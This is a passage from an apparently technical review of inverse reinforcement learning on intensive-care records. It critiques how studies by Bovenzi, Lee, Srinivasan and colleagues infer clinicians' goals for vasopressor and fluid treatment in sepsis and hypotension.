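| Normal lactate only | 10% | −2.20 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 0 |
| Both, 80 high to 20 normal | 74% | about +1.05 |

Clinicians have a strong preference about whether each of these patients gets a vasopressor, but it depends on a measurement that the cluster ignores. If they favor the drug for half the patients and oppose it for the other half, the result is zero, which suggests that they don't mind either way. More data wouldn't help, since a million patients in the same proportions would also give zero.

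The result also depends on the mix of patients. Changing the mix from an even split to an 80–20 split raises the inferred preference from 0 to 1.05, even though no clinician treats anyone differently. Two hospitals with identical practice could therefore appear to have different aims.

The merged preference is smaller than the weighted average of the two original ones. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), a theoretical study of merging states, defines a merged state's reward as a weighted sum of its members' rewards. With an 80 to 20 split, that would be 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20 = 1.32. IRL gives 1.05 because it uses only the combined share of 74% and takes the log-odds of that share, ln(0.74/0.26).

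Separating the two kinds of patient fixes the bias but brings back the problem of small samples. If the high-lactate cluster has 20 patients and 18 received a vasopressor, the estimate is +2.20 with a standard error of about 0.75. With 2,000 patients and the same share receiving a vasopressor, the standard error is about 0.07.

Merging the clusters also causes trouble if the analyst treats departures from the majority as errors. Of 100 patients, 80 with high lactate and 20 with normal lactate, 26 went without a vasopressor, and 18 of those had normal lactate. Most of the apparent errors would therefore be the usual care for patients with normal lactate. Removing all 26 would leave only records of patients who received a vasopressor.

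### Removing trajectories that deviate from the consensus

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, use IRL to look for poor treatment decisions. They point out that judging decisions by outcomes alone is unfair, because some clinicians may treat sicker patients. So they compare each clinician with the others in the data, remove the trajectories that deviate most, and infer the reward again.

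They used diagnosis codes to select 6,224 patients with sepsis and 4,488 with hypotension (low blood pressure) from MIMIC-IV data covering 2008 to 2019. For each condition, they used k-means to sort the measurements into 200 clusters, because maximum entropy IRL needs a finite list of states. They gave each cluster a reward between −1 and 1. They also removed extreme values and clusters with fewer than ten members, because they found that IRL otherwise "tended to focus on signals from unreasonable states".

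The sepsis model has five treatment options: no treatment, ventilation, glucocorticoids (steroid drugs), antibiotics and vasoactive drugs, which include vasopressors. The options don't include fluids or combinations of treatments, although a patient in septic shock would normally receive antibiotics and a vasopressor together.

The sepsis clusters use five measurements: heart rate, mean blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and the percentage of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. They don't use lactate, so the two kinds of patient in the merging example could easily share a cluster. Bovenzi and colleagues attach rewards to states, whereas the example attaches them to treatments, so their model can explain a treatment only by the clusters it tends to lead to. The example's exact figures therefore don't apply, but the problem remains because the model still predicts the same treatment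 for both kinds of patient.

The first round of IRL uses all the trajectories. Bovenzi and colleagues then score every treatment by the average reward of the cluster that follows:

E(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) R(s′)

At each step they subtract the score of the best treatment from the score of the one the clinician chose. The overall score of a trajectory with n steps is

C = [exp(d₁) × exp(d₂) × … × exp(dₙ)]^(1/n)

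where d₁ to dₙ are these differences. This is the same as taking the exponential of the average difference. A trajectory of three decisions with differences of 0, −0.3 and 0 has an average of −0.1 and a score of about 0.90, while always choosing the best treatment gives a score of 1. In the main analysis, the researchers kept the better-scoring half of the trajectories and ran IRL again on those. They reason that a trajectory with a few decisions known to be poor probably contains others that they haven't detected.

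The score compares only the rewards at the next step, whereas maximum entropy IRL assumes that clinicians care about the whole trajectory. Suppose one treatment leads to rewards of 0.2 and then 0.6, and another to 0.5 and then −0.5. The first is better over two steps (0.8 against 0), but the score counts it as a deviation of 0.3 because its first reward is lower by that amount. This could penalise antibiotics, which take longer to help than a vasopressor takes to raise blood pressure.

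The researchers also tried removing trajectories by their likelihood, but rejected the method because it handled deviations poorly. The problem comes from their formula, which multiplies the transition probabilities only for the steps at which the clinician followed the inferred policy. A trajectory that never follows the policy therefore gets a likelihood of 1, the highest possible.

### What the sepsis rewards look like

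Bovenzi and colleagues compared the 25 clusters with the highest rewards and the 25 with the lowest, before and after removing half of the trajectories. The averages for sepsis were:

| Measurement | Highest rewards, before | Highest rewards, after | Lowest rewards, before | Lowest rewards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 90.6 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 93.9 |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 75.6 | 72.5 | 88.8 | 100.5 |
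| Breathing rate (breaths/min) | 21.7 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.9 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| Inspired oxygen (%) | 97 | 100 | 91 | 94 |

They conclude that removal brings the best clusters closer to clinical norms, which is true of heart rate but not of oxygen. Room air is 21% oxygen, and clinicians give 100% to patients whose lungs are failing or who are being put on a ventilator. Taken literally, the inferred reward would mean that clinicians most want their septic patients to be on pure oxygen, which nobody aims for. The paper doesn't settle why the reward came out this way, and the explanations that follow are conjecture.

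The high reward might come from the treatments themselves. Clinicians set the oxygen level, just as they set the vasopressor dose that counts toward SOFA. If they often ventilate septic patients, and ventilated patients move into high-oxygen clusters, a reward that depends only on the patient's state can account for the ventilation only if those clusters have a high reward. The high reward would then reflect how clinicians treat these patients, even though the patients are very ill.

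Data processing seems at least as likely an explanation. When a value was missing, Bovenzi and colleagues carried the last reading forward, or used a normal value recommended by a physician if there was no earlier reading. Clinicians may set oxygen to 100% when ventilation begins and lower it later, so a gap in the records could preserve the high setting for hours. Units could also have been mixed up. If some readings were percentages and others fractions, a program that capped everything at 1 would turn 40% into 100%.

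A processing problem seems more likely. After removal, inspired oxygen is 100% in all of the best clusters, with a standard deviation of zero. Even the worst clusters average above 90%, while the corresponding averages in the hypotension data, from the same hospital, are 49% to 56%. A preference among clinicians could explain why good clusters differ from bad ones, but not why nearly every patient with sepsis appears to be breathing almost pure oxygen.

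The lowest rewards look odd too. Before removal, the worst clusters have a more normal average heart rate and blood pressure than the best ones. But the worst clusters vary widely, with standard deviations of 47 mmHg for blood pressure and 3.7 °C for temperature. Some of them must have values far from those of ordinary patients, and recording errors may partly explain this. The cut-off of ten members would not remove an error that affected ten or more records.

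The sepsis rewards also varied a lot between the first and second rounds, and did so in repeated runs. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that sepsis and hypotension may progress or respond to treatment differently. The choice of optimiser could also explain the variation. For hypotension, they started every weight at 1.0 and used an exponential form of gradient ascent, the kind of optimiser that Ziebart and colleagues credit with restraining the weights. For sepsis, they used ordinary gradient ascent from random starting weights. The weights for rare clusters could have stayed close to their random starting values, which would make the two rounds differ even with the same trajectories. Separating these explanations would require running both diseases through the same optimiser.

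### Whether the removed trajectories were worse

Bovenzi and colleagues found no association between removal and death in hospital, either for sepsis (p = 0.51) or hypotension (p = 0.29). If the removed trajectories contained worse care, one might expect more of those patients to have died. They reply that death is only one outcome and that patients start in different conditions. That is fair, and good care of a very sick patient can still end in death. But the result does not support their statement that deviations "cause worse outcomes for patients".

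In the reported results, low-scoring trajectories tend to end in clusters with lower rewards. This is weak evidence of harm, because both the scores and the final rewards come from inverse reinforcement learning on the same records. If the rewards are wrong, the two can still agree regardless of how the patients fared.

Bovenzi and colleagues report that their main trends also held when they kept 20% or 80% of the trajectories. They give detailed results only for hypotension, and these are less consistent than this suggests. When they kept 20%, average heart rate in the best clusters rose from 77 to 103 and lactate from 1.9 to 2.1, both away from normal values. As a control, they also removed half of the trajectories at random. In the worst clusters, this changed average blood pressure by 12.7 mmHg, compared with 1.2 mmHg when they removed half by deviation score. Lactate showed the opposite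 pattern, changing by 0.03 after random removal and 0.77 after removal by score.

The results vary even before poor decisions are removed. The average breathing rate in the worst hypotension clusters is 38 breaths per minute in the main comparison and 52 in the supplementary one. This difference must come from something else, such as a new clustering or another run of the algorithm, and it is much larger than many of the changes that the researchers attribute to removing poor decisions.

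The paper's introduction reports a difference between Black and White patients in the sepsis data, but its results and discussion report that difference in the hypotension data and find no significant difference for sepsis. The results section is more reliable because it gives the statistical tests. Among hypotension patients, the gap between the care received and the inferred consensus was larger for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026).

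The researchers think the difference in reward between Black and White patients may point to disparities in the quality of care. The difference was 0.0098 on a scale from −1 to 1. The data included 349 Black patients and 3,843 White patients, so the consensus mostly describes how clinicians treat White patients. A larger gap could mean that Black patients received worse care, or that they had different illnesses that called for different treatment.

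Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clear consensus, while real clinicians differ in training, experience and resources. They also warn that the first round learns from the same poor decisions it is meant to detect, so an inaccurate first reward could lead them to remove examples of good care. A clinician may also deviate from the consensus because of information that is missing from the records, which is the subject of *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

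As a remedy, they propose running the first round from many random starts and removing only the trajectories that rank low every time. This should help with unstable rewards in rare clusters, but not with cases where a clinician withheld a vasopressor because lactate was normal, since the sepsis model doesn't include lactate in any run.

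## Learning a reward from continuous measurements without a simulator

Clustering makes every patient in a group share one reward. Calculating the reward directly from the measurements avoids this, so two patients who differ slightly usually get slightly different rewards. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) did this for vasopressor doses in sepsis in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*. They wanted to find out what clinicians aim for with these drugs and whether it matches their stated aims. Their method adapts Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, usually known as max-margin IRL, to hospital records.

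### How max-margin IRL finds the weights

As before, the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s,a) = w · φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

Here φ lists features of the patient's state and treatment, and w lists their unknown weights. The discounted feature averages of a policy π, known as its feature expectations, are

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + …]

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). In each round, the algorithm looks for the weights that make the margin t as large as possible while

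w · μ(clinicians) ≥ w · μ(rival) + t

for every rival policy found so far. The weights can have a total length of at most 1, since otherwise doubling them would double the margin.

The two-state example applies here too, with γ = 0.9 and a patient who starts with low pressure. One feature counts the reviews at which the pressure is adequate, and the other counts dose increases. The clinicians raise the dose when pressure is low and hold it otherwise.

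| Policy | Adequate pressure | Dose increases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Never raise the dose | 7.3 | 0 |
| Raise the dose at every review | 8.8 | 10 |

Suppose the first rival policy never raises the dose. The clinicians have higher totals on both features, so the algorithm gives both a positive weight, 0.77 for adequate pressure and 0.64 for each dose increase. The best policy under this reward raises the dose at every review, even when the pressure is already adequate. Once the algorithm adds that policy as a rival, the weights change to 0.99 for adequate pressure and −0.15 for each dose increase. The best policy under the new weights is the clinicians' own. No weights can score the clinicians above their own policy, so the algorithm stops.

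The weights depend entirely on how the clinicians differ from the rivals found so far. Abbeel and Ng point out that finding the weights is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a commentary on their paper, treats the "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the rivals. A classifier can use any difference that separates the two, whether or not anyone cares about it. In the example, a range of dose penalties fits the clinicians' choices, and the algorithm chose 0.15 because of the margin rule and the rivals it happened to find.

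### Why fixed records make this hard

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, if the algorithm can work out the feature expectations of each rival policy. With a simulator, it can do this by running the policy many times. Hospital records give the clinicians' feature expectations directly, as averages over patients, but they don't show what would have happened under another policy. For example, if no clinician raised the dose of a patient with adequate pressure, the records can't show how such patients would have fared on a higher dose.

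This is still a problem. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, warn that a sepsis program searching for the highest value tends to select rarely given treatments, whose estimated values are extrapolations.

This difficulty arises twice in every round of max-margin IRL, which has to find the best policy for the new weights and then estimate that policy's feature expectations. To find the best policy, Lee and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each treatment. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) showed that extrapolation errors make DQN ineffective on a fixed dataset that doesn't resemble what its own policy would produce.

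Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011) proposed LSTD-μ, a method for estimating feature expectations, in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*. The expected total of the features from now on equals the features now plus the discounted expected total from the next state on, so the analyst can learn from single recorded steps without needing whole trajectories under the rival policy. Lee and colleagues considered the method's linear model too sensitive to the choice of features and to which patients the data cover, so they replaced it with a neural network.

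### Successor features

The network estimates successor features, which are feature expectations that start from a particular state and treatment. For each recorded step, in which a patient in state s received treatment a and moved to state s′, the network learns to predict the target

y = φ(s,a) + γ E[μ(s′,a′)]

The next state s′ comes from the records, but a′ is the treatment that the rival policy would choose there. If the trajectory ends at this step, the target is φ(s,a). Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the target. The target equation is a Bellman equation, the same kind that reinforcement learning uses for rewards, applied to each feature separately.

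Suppose one feature counts windows with a MAP below 65. A patient has low pressure now, and the rival policy would give the highest vasopressor dose in the next window. If the network predicts a discounted total of 3.0 low-pressure windows from that point, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. If clinicians never gave such a patient the highest dose, the records contain no data that could correct the 3.0, but the network still learns from a target that includes it.

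Lee and colleagues stopped training when the error on held-out records fell below a threshold. Each target includes the network's own prediction, so a small error shows that the network's predictions are consistent with one another. Those predictions could still be wrong about patients treated under the rival policy.

### Copying clinicians first

Lee and colleagues' answer is to begin with a rival that closely resembles the clinicians, since the records then cover most of what it would do. They call their method for finding one Transition-Regularized Imitation Learning (TRIL). It trains a single neural network to predict both the clinician's dose and the patient's next state, by minimising

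L = dose prediction error + λ × next-state prediction error

with λ set to 1.4. The two predictions share the network's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between its inputs and outputs.

The IRL algorithm then uses TRIL's dose predictions as its starting policy, known as a warm start. TRIL's hidden layers provide the features for the reward, so nobody has to decide in advance whether "MAP below 65" or "lactate above 2" belongs in it. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, which the network learned for its predictions and which can depend on the original measurements in complicated ways.

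These features describe only the state, so Lee and colleagues have to add the dose. They say they attach a code for the dose to the state features. Taken literally, this means a given dose would add the same amount to every patient's reward, but the rewards they report rule this out. More likely, each dose has its own set of weights, as in a version they describe for their simulated tasks.

From there, the algorithm repeats the max-margin steps for at most ten rounds, and it usually finished in fewer than five. It stops when the margin falls to 0.1 or when its accuracy at predicting clinicians' treatments changes by less than 5% between rounds. Lee and colleagues found the accuracy rule useful for stability, because without a simulator there is no independent signal that the process has gone wrong. (Their printed algorithm seems to contain a sign error in the margin constraint, since weights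 of zero would satisfy it.)

### The sepsis experiment

The researchers selected 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They described each four-hour window by 46 measurements and sorted vasopressor doses into five bins, as in the AI Clinician. They treated fluids and mechanical ventilation as part of the patient's state. A trajectory had at most 20 windows and ended when the patient left intensive care or died in hospital.

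They trained the models on 80% of the data and measured action matching on the other 20%, in three trials. The top-1 score is ordinary action matching, and the top-3 score is the share of decisions in which the clinician's bin was among the three the model ranked highest. Besides LSTD-μ, they tested SCIRL, an earlier IRL method that uses feature expectations to train a treatment classifier. Both used the same initial TRIL policy and features as the new method.

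| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with successor features | 79 ± 5% | 90 ± 3% |
| TRIL, the imitation network that started it | 80 ± 2% | 91 ± 1% |
| LSTD-μ | 39 ± 4% | 69 ± 3% |
| SCIRL | 36 ± 5% | 61 ± 4% |
| Imitation without next-state prediction | 29 ± 5% | 58 ± 4% |
| Random choice | 20 ± 1% | 49 ± 6% |

Lee and colleagues credit next-state prediction with the jump from 29% to 80%. They argue that learning how patients change helps the network predict doses and gives it better features. This could plausibly explain some improvement, but 29% seems too low for ordinary imitation. Three bins picked at random out of five should include the clinician's choice 60% of the time, so the plain network's top-3 score is no better than chance.

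Always predicting no vasopressor would also easily beat 29%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), whose set-up Lee and colleagues followed, found that clinicians rarely gave vasopressors unless SOFA scores were very high. In the AI Clinician's similar cohort, only 35% of patients received one. If those patients received it in half of their windows, and all patients had about the same number of windows, always predicting no vasopressor would match more than 80% of decisions. Lee and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear whether 79% is impressive.

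Later tests on other treatments also suggest that the plain imitation network performed unusually badly. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, ran Lee and colleagues' published code on 5,833 MIMIC-III patients, with one decision a day. For ventilation alone, the IRL method matched 86.5% of decisions and plain imitation matched 86.1%. For ventilation and antibiotics together, the IRL method matched 68.2% and plain imitation 69.6%. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained similar figures for the IRL method, about 87% and 68%.

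The results on simulated control tasks conflict. Lee and colleagues reported that their method did as well as the TRIL network or better. Jarrett and colleagues found that the same method did worse than plain imitation in all 20 comparisons, across four tasks with 1 to 15 demonstrations. On a pole-balancing task with 15 demonstrations, for example, it scored 0.65, while plain imitation scored almost 1, the expert's level. Jarrett and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they used fewer demonstrations than Lee and colleagues' larger tests, which used up to 1,000. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that inferring a reward contributes much to the sepsis method's accuracy.

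### How much of the agreement comes from copying

TRIL matched 80% of clinicians' decisions before the algorithm had inferred any reward, and IRL then matched 79%. The starting policy and the features both came from a network trained to copy clinicians, so the agreement may come from that training rather than from the inferred reward. The stopping rule could strengthen this effect, because it ends the process once accuracy settles, possibly while the policy is still close to the starting one.

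The older methods' scores are some evidence against this explanation. LSTD-μ and SCIRL had the same features and starting policy but scored 39% and 36%, so a good starting policy doesn't guarantee a good match. The successor-feature network evidently did something the linear methods could not, and the simplest interpretation is that it kept what TRIL had learned.

Without TRIL, the new method did not converge on the sepsis data, so it depends heavily on TRIL. But removing TRIL removes both the starting policy and the features, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered. To find out, one could keep the starting policy and take the features from a network trained only to predict the patient's next state. If action matching stayed near 79%, we would at least know that the features don't have to come from a network trained to copy doses.

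Lee and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the warm start is not itself IRL and that the final policy comes from planning. The DQN looks for the policy that earns the most reward, so if it arrives at the clinicians' doses, the algorithm must have found a reward that produces them. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the method merely repeats TRIL's output, because an arbitrary reward would be unlikely to lead a planner to the clinicians' doses.

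However, it is easy to write a reward that makes planning end in imitation. Give 1 point for the clinicians' usual dose in each state and 0 for any other dose. Choosing the usual dose earns the maximum at every step, so it is the best possible policy, however treatments affect patients. Chan and van der Schaar give a general formula for recovering such an implied reward from a learned policy:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′))]

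This rearranges the equations of maximum causal entropy IRL, with Q as the policy's score for each treatment. Jarrett and colleagues make the related point that plain imitation amounts to IRL with no restrictions on the reward.

In practice, therefore, the restriction on which rewards the algorithm may choose separates the two. In Lee and colleagues' method, the reward must be a weighted sum of TRIL's features, which TRIL learned partly because they help predict the clinician's dose. This restriction probably does little to rule out a reward for giving the usual dose.

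### A reaction or a goal

The rewards that Lee and colleagues plot look much like this. The plots compare the reward for giving no vasopressor with the reward for giving a high dose as blood pressure, heart rate or platelet count changes. When blood pressure is low, a high dose earns a high reward and no dose earns a penalty. When blood pressure is stable, giving no vasopressor is better. The same happens when heart rate is high or platelet count is low, and clinical experts judged all these patterns sensible.

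Lee and colleagues' case for IRL is that it can reveal what an expert wishes to achieve, "rather than simply what they are reacting to". But a reward for a high dose when pressure is low describes a reaction, because it shows when clinicians give the drug but not what they hope will happen next.

In the two-state example, suppose the reward is 1 for raising the dose when pressure is low and 1 for holding it when pressure is adequate. A clinician who follows this rule receives 1 at every review, for a discounted total of 10. The total is still 10 if raising the dose restores the pressure only 10% of the time instead of 80%, so a nearly useless drug scores as well as an effective one. If the reward is instead 1 for adequate pressure, the same drop in effectiveness lowers the total from 8.8 to 4.7. Only the second reward could help choose between two vasopressors, and such uses are supposed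 to make a reward more valuable than a copied policy.

Lee and colleagues' reward might still contain a goal. If the reward were higher for giving no drug to a stable patient than for giving a high dose to a patient in shock, a planner could increase its reward by getting patients from shock to stability. In their discussion, they compare treatments within the same condition and don't examine this possibility.

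The platelet result is the clearest sign that the reward reflects how clinicians react to a patient's condition. A vasopressor doesn't correct a low platelet count, so clinicians can't be giving it for that purpose. Low platelets are common in severe sepsis, and the reward probably reflects the high doses that the sickest patients tend to get.

Four-hour windows may lead the algorithm to infer such rewards. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, call vasopressor treatment "a highly reactive intervention" whose effect is almost instantaneous. Blood pressure may therefore fall and recover within the same window as the dose. If the benefit doesn't appear in a later state, the algorithm can account for the dose only by rewarding the dose itself.

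The state also leaves out the previous vasopressor dose, which is not among the 46 measurements. A patient with a MAP of 75 on a high dose of norepinephrine looks the same as one with the same MAP on none, although stopping the drug would be dangerous for the first. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) criticises this approach to IRL for relying on the Markov assumption.

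Chan and van der Schaar found a similar pattern for ventilation with a different method, which learns a policy and a probability distribution over rewards together. Their reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rises as blood oxygen drops below average, which also looks like a rule for when to ventilate. They explain that when a reward depends on the treatment as well as the state, some of what the policy should learn about the consequences of treatment ends up in the reward. They also fitted a reward that depends only on the patient's state, and blood pressure had the largest weight in it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the distribution over rewards from Chan and van der Schaar's method seems to be inaccurate even in a simple grid world.

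## Rewards written as ranges of vital signs that a clinician can read

A reward that depends only on the patient's state can't credit clinicians just for giving the usual dose. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, inferred such a reward for treatment with vasopressors and fluids. They expressed it in ranges, such as low blood pressure together with low urine output, so that a clinician could check it. They chose ranges because the intensive-care doctors they interviewed tended to think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning, rather than as a point on a continuous scale.

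### How adversarial IRL works

The method builds on adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains two models against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that looks at a transition (a state, an action and the next state) and estimates whether it comes from the expert's records or from the policy. Each round has four steps:

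1. Run the policy to generate transitions.
2. Train the discriminator to separate them from the recorded ones.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward, which is higher for transitions that look recorded.
4. Improve the policy on that reward.

Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess. Its estimate that a transition is recorded is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

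where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing the action and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The reward in step 3 is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for raising the vasopressor dose in some state, but the policy raises it only 20% of the time. D is then 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, so the policy learns to raise the dose more often. Once it does so 60% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.

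At that point, exp(f) is simply the expert's probability of choosing the action, so f contains no more than a copied policy would. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The inferred reward, g, depends only on the state. The other two terms form a correction, called a shaping term, that accounts for where a transition leads without changing which policy is best. In the ideal case, h is the value V of each state.

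In the two-state example, g is 1 and h is 10 when pressure is adequate, and g is 0 and h is about 8.8 when it is low. With γ = 0.9, f for a patient with low pressure is about +0.2 if the pressure recovers by the next review and −0.9 if it doesn't. The chance of recovery is 80% if the dose is raised and 30% if it is held, so f averages about 0 for raising the dose and −0.55 for holding it. f therefore includes the preference for raising the dose, while g contains only the goal of adequate pressure.

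Fu and colleagues tested this on small random decision problems with 16 states, only one of which gave a reward. The method recovered the true reward when g could depend only on the state, but when g could also depend on the action, it learned a reward that mostly reflected the expert's preferences between actions. After they changed the transition probabilities, a policy trained on this action-dependent reward did little better than random choice.

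The proof that g matches the true reward, apart from a constant, assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the true reward depends only on the state. The first assumption is false in intensive care and the second is doubtful. Restricting the reward to the state can also hurt performance. On one simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892, the version that could also use the action scored 1,840, and random behaviour scored 988.

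### Generating transitions from hospital records

Step 1 normally requires a simulator. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez replaced it with a search through the records. Given a state and a proposed treatment, they find the most similar recorded states in which patients received that treatment, and take the next state from one of those patients. If there are too few matches, they search more widely or use the most similar treatment that has matches.

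Every next state therefore comes from a real patient, which keeps the model from producing implausible ones. However, consecutive steps of a generated trajectory can come from different patients. For a rare treatment, the next state may come from a patient who received a different dose or was not very similar. Patients who received high doses were probably also sicker in ways that the search doesn't capture, which would make the drug look less effective than it is.

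These problems are worst when the policy differs greatly from usual practice, so the researchers started training from a copied policy, as Lee and colleagues did. They also trained the discriminator with the Wasserstein GAN rule because they saw signs of instability with the standard one. This rule trains the discriminator to widen the gap between the average scores of recorded and generated transitions. The scores can be any number, but the printed algorithm still computes the reward from log D, which requires a probability. Fu and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't apply directly to this version.

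### Learning where the ranges begin

For g, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used a neural decision tree, a design that Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales (2018) proposed in *Deep Neural Decision Trees*. An ordinary decision tree sorts patients by rules such as "MAP below 65". Neural networks learn by making small adjustments, which is difficult with an abrupt rule, so Yang and colleagues made the boundaries soft. With two cut-points, β₁ and β₂, a measurement x gets a score for each of three ranges:

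low: x

medium: 2x − β₁

high: 3x − β₁ − β₂

The range that contains x has the highest score. The network then takes the exponential of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives three shares that add up to 1.

Suppose the cut-points for MAP are 47 and 70 mmHg. A patient at 55 mmHg gets scores of 55, 63 and 48 for the low, medium and high ranges, which puts the patient almost entirely in the medium range. At 48 mmHg, the scores are 48, 49 and 27, so the patient is 73% in the medium range and 27% in the low range. Dividing the scores by a number below 1 first would sharpen the boundary. Because the shares change smoothly as the cut-points move, the network can learn the cut-points and the rewards together. The analyst chooses only the number of ranges for each measurement.

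The tree gives each combination of ranges its own reward. If the patient with a pressure of 48 also has clearly low urine output, g is 73% of the reward for "medium pressure, low urine" plus 27% of the reward for "low pressure, low urine".

With three ranges per measurement, each added measurement triples the number of combinations. Five measurements make 3⁵ = 243, while the 18 that Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had for each time step would make about 387 million. They therefore consulted clinicians and kept five: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. They also added a penalty that pushes weak rewards toward zero, which left about 73 of the 243 combinations with a notable reward. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still lists the rapid growth in combinations among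 the design's limitations.

### The data and the match with clinicians

The researchers studied treatment for low blood pressure in general, so their 16,502 adults from MIMIC-III did not all have sepsis. They list filters for age (over 15) and amount of data (between 6 and 360 hours) but no blood-pressure threshold, so the cohort probably includes many patients whose pressure was never a concern. There were 25 treatments, as in the AI Clinician. The state included flags for measurements that had changed since the previous step, which partly addresses the problem of old values looking new.

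Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used half-hour time steps. These suit a reward based on the state, because a vasopressor's effect on blood pressure is more likely to appear at the next step than with four-hour windows. They also create many steps at which little happens. The researchers describe the distribution of treatments as hugely imbalanced, so they show which treatments the models confuse with one another. Comparing the models with a rule that always picks the most common treatment would have made the overall scores easier to judge.

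| Model | Action matching |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, trained to copy clinicians | 73.7% |
| Adversarial IRL with an unrestricted neural network as the reward | 71.1% |
| Adversarial IRL with the readable reward | 64.4% |

The readable reward does 6.7 percentage points worse than the unrestricted one. Part of the gap may arise because the readable reward uses only five measurements, while the unrestricted network could use the whole state. Another part may come from the ranges, since patients with a MAP of 50 and 64 get nearly the same reward if both values are well inside the medium range. Training an unrestricted network on the same five measurements would separate these two effects.

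Most errors were small, with one drug a single level too high or too low. The main mismatches were at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that clinicians consider many things that the five measurements and their ranges leave out. The reward's weakness at high doses matters because patients on those doses are often the ones for whom clinicians face the hardest trade-offs.

The researchers also checked whether the unrestricted reward could be reduced to simple rules. They fitted an ordinary decision tree with up to 243 leaves to it, and the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the rewards were spread evenly over that scale, always predicting 0 would give an error of only about 0.58. The readable reward should therefore be treated as a separate reward, not as a summary of the more accurate one.

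The warm start may also account for some of the 64.4%. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) trained a related method on MIMIC-III patients with low blood pressure. Early in training, they penalized departures from a copy of the clinicians' policy. Without this penalty, action matching fell from 74.7% to 12.9%.

### One intensivist's review

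Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the readable reward to a practising intensivist and asked how its ranges compared with the values that lead clinicians to intensify treatment. They didn't show him the unrestricted reward because they had no clear way to summarise it.

He found the upper range for blood pressure sensible, and the boundary for low urine output matched the level at which he would act. The ranges for heart rate, lactate and creatinine differed from his. He suggested that vasopressors and fluids mainly target blood pressure and urine output, so the records might contain weaker signals about the other measures.

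The boundary for low blood pressure was around 47 mmHg, which was lower than he expected. He thought it might still make sense as a situation to avoid, since a clinician might act at 55 to keep the patient from reaching 47. A reward describes how bad a state is, so it need not change at the point where treatment starts. But this reasoning also makes the result hard to fault, because a reader could interpret a boundary at 65 as the target and a boundary at 47 as the danger that the target is meant to prevent. SCCM regards staying within about 5 mmHg of its initial target of 65 as reasonable, so 47 is well below what clinicians would normally accept. Only two cut-points were available, so the upper one may correspond to the usual target.

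The direction of the rewards mostly agreed with his view. Higher blood pressure and urine output earned higher rewards, and he confirmed that the treatments are meant to raise both. The trends for the other three measurements fitted his idea of better health. The combination with the lowest reward was low blood pressure, low urine output, high heart rate, and medium lactate and creatinine. High lactate might be expected to earn even less, but perhaps too few patients had it alongside the other values for the model to learn this.

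The intermediate rewards were less convincing. In some cases, the model penalised creatinine more than blood pressure, which puzzled the intensivist because fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that such inconsistencies may arise because the reward reproduces clinicians' behaviour only approximately.

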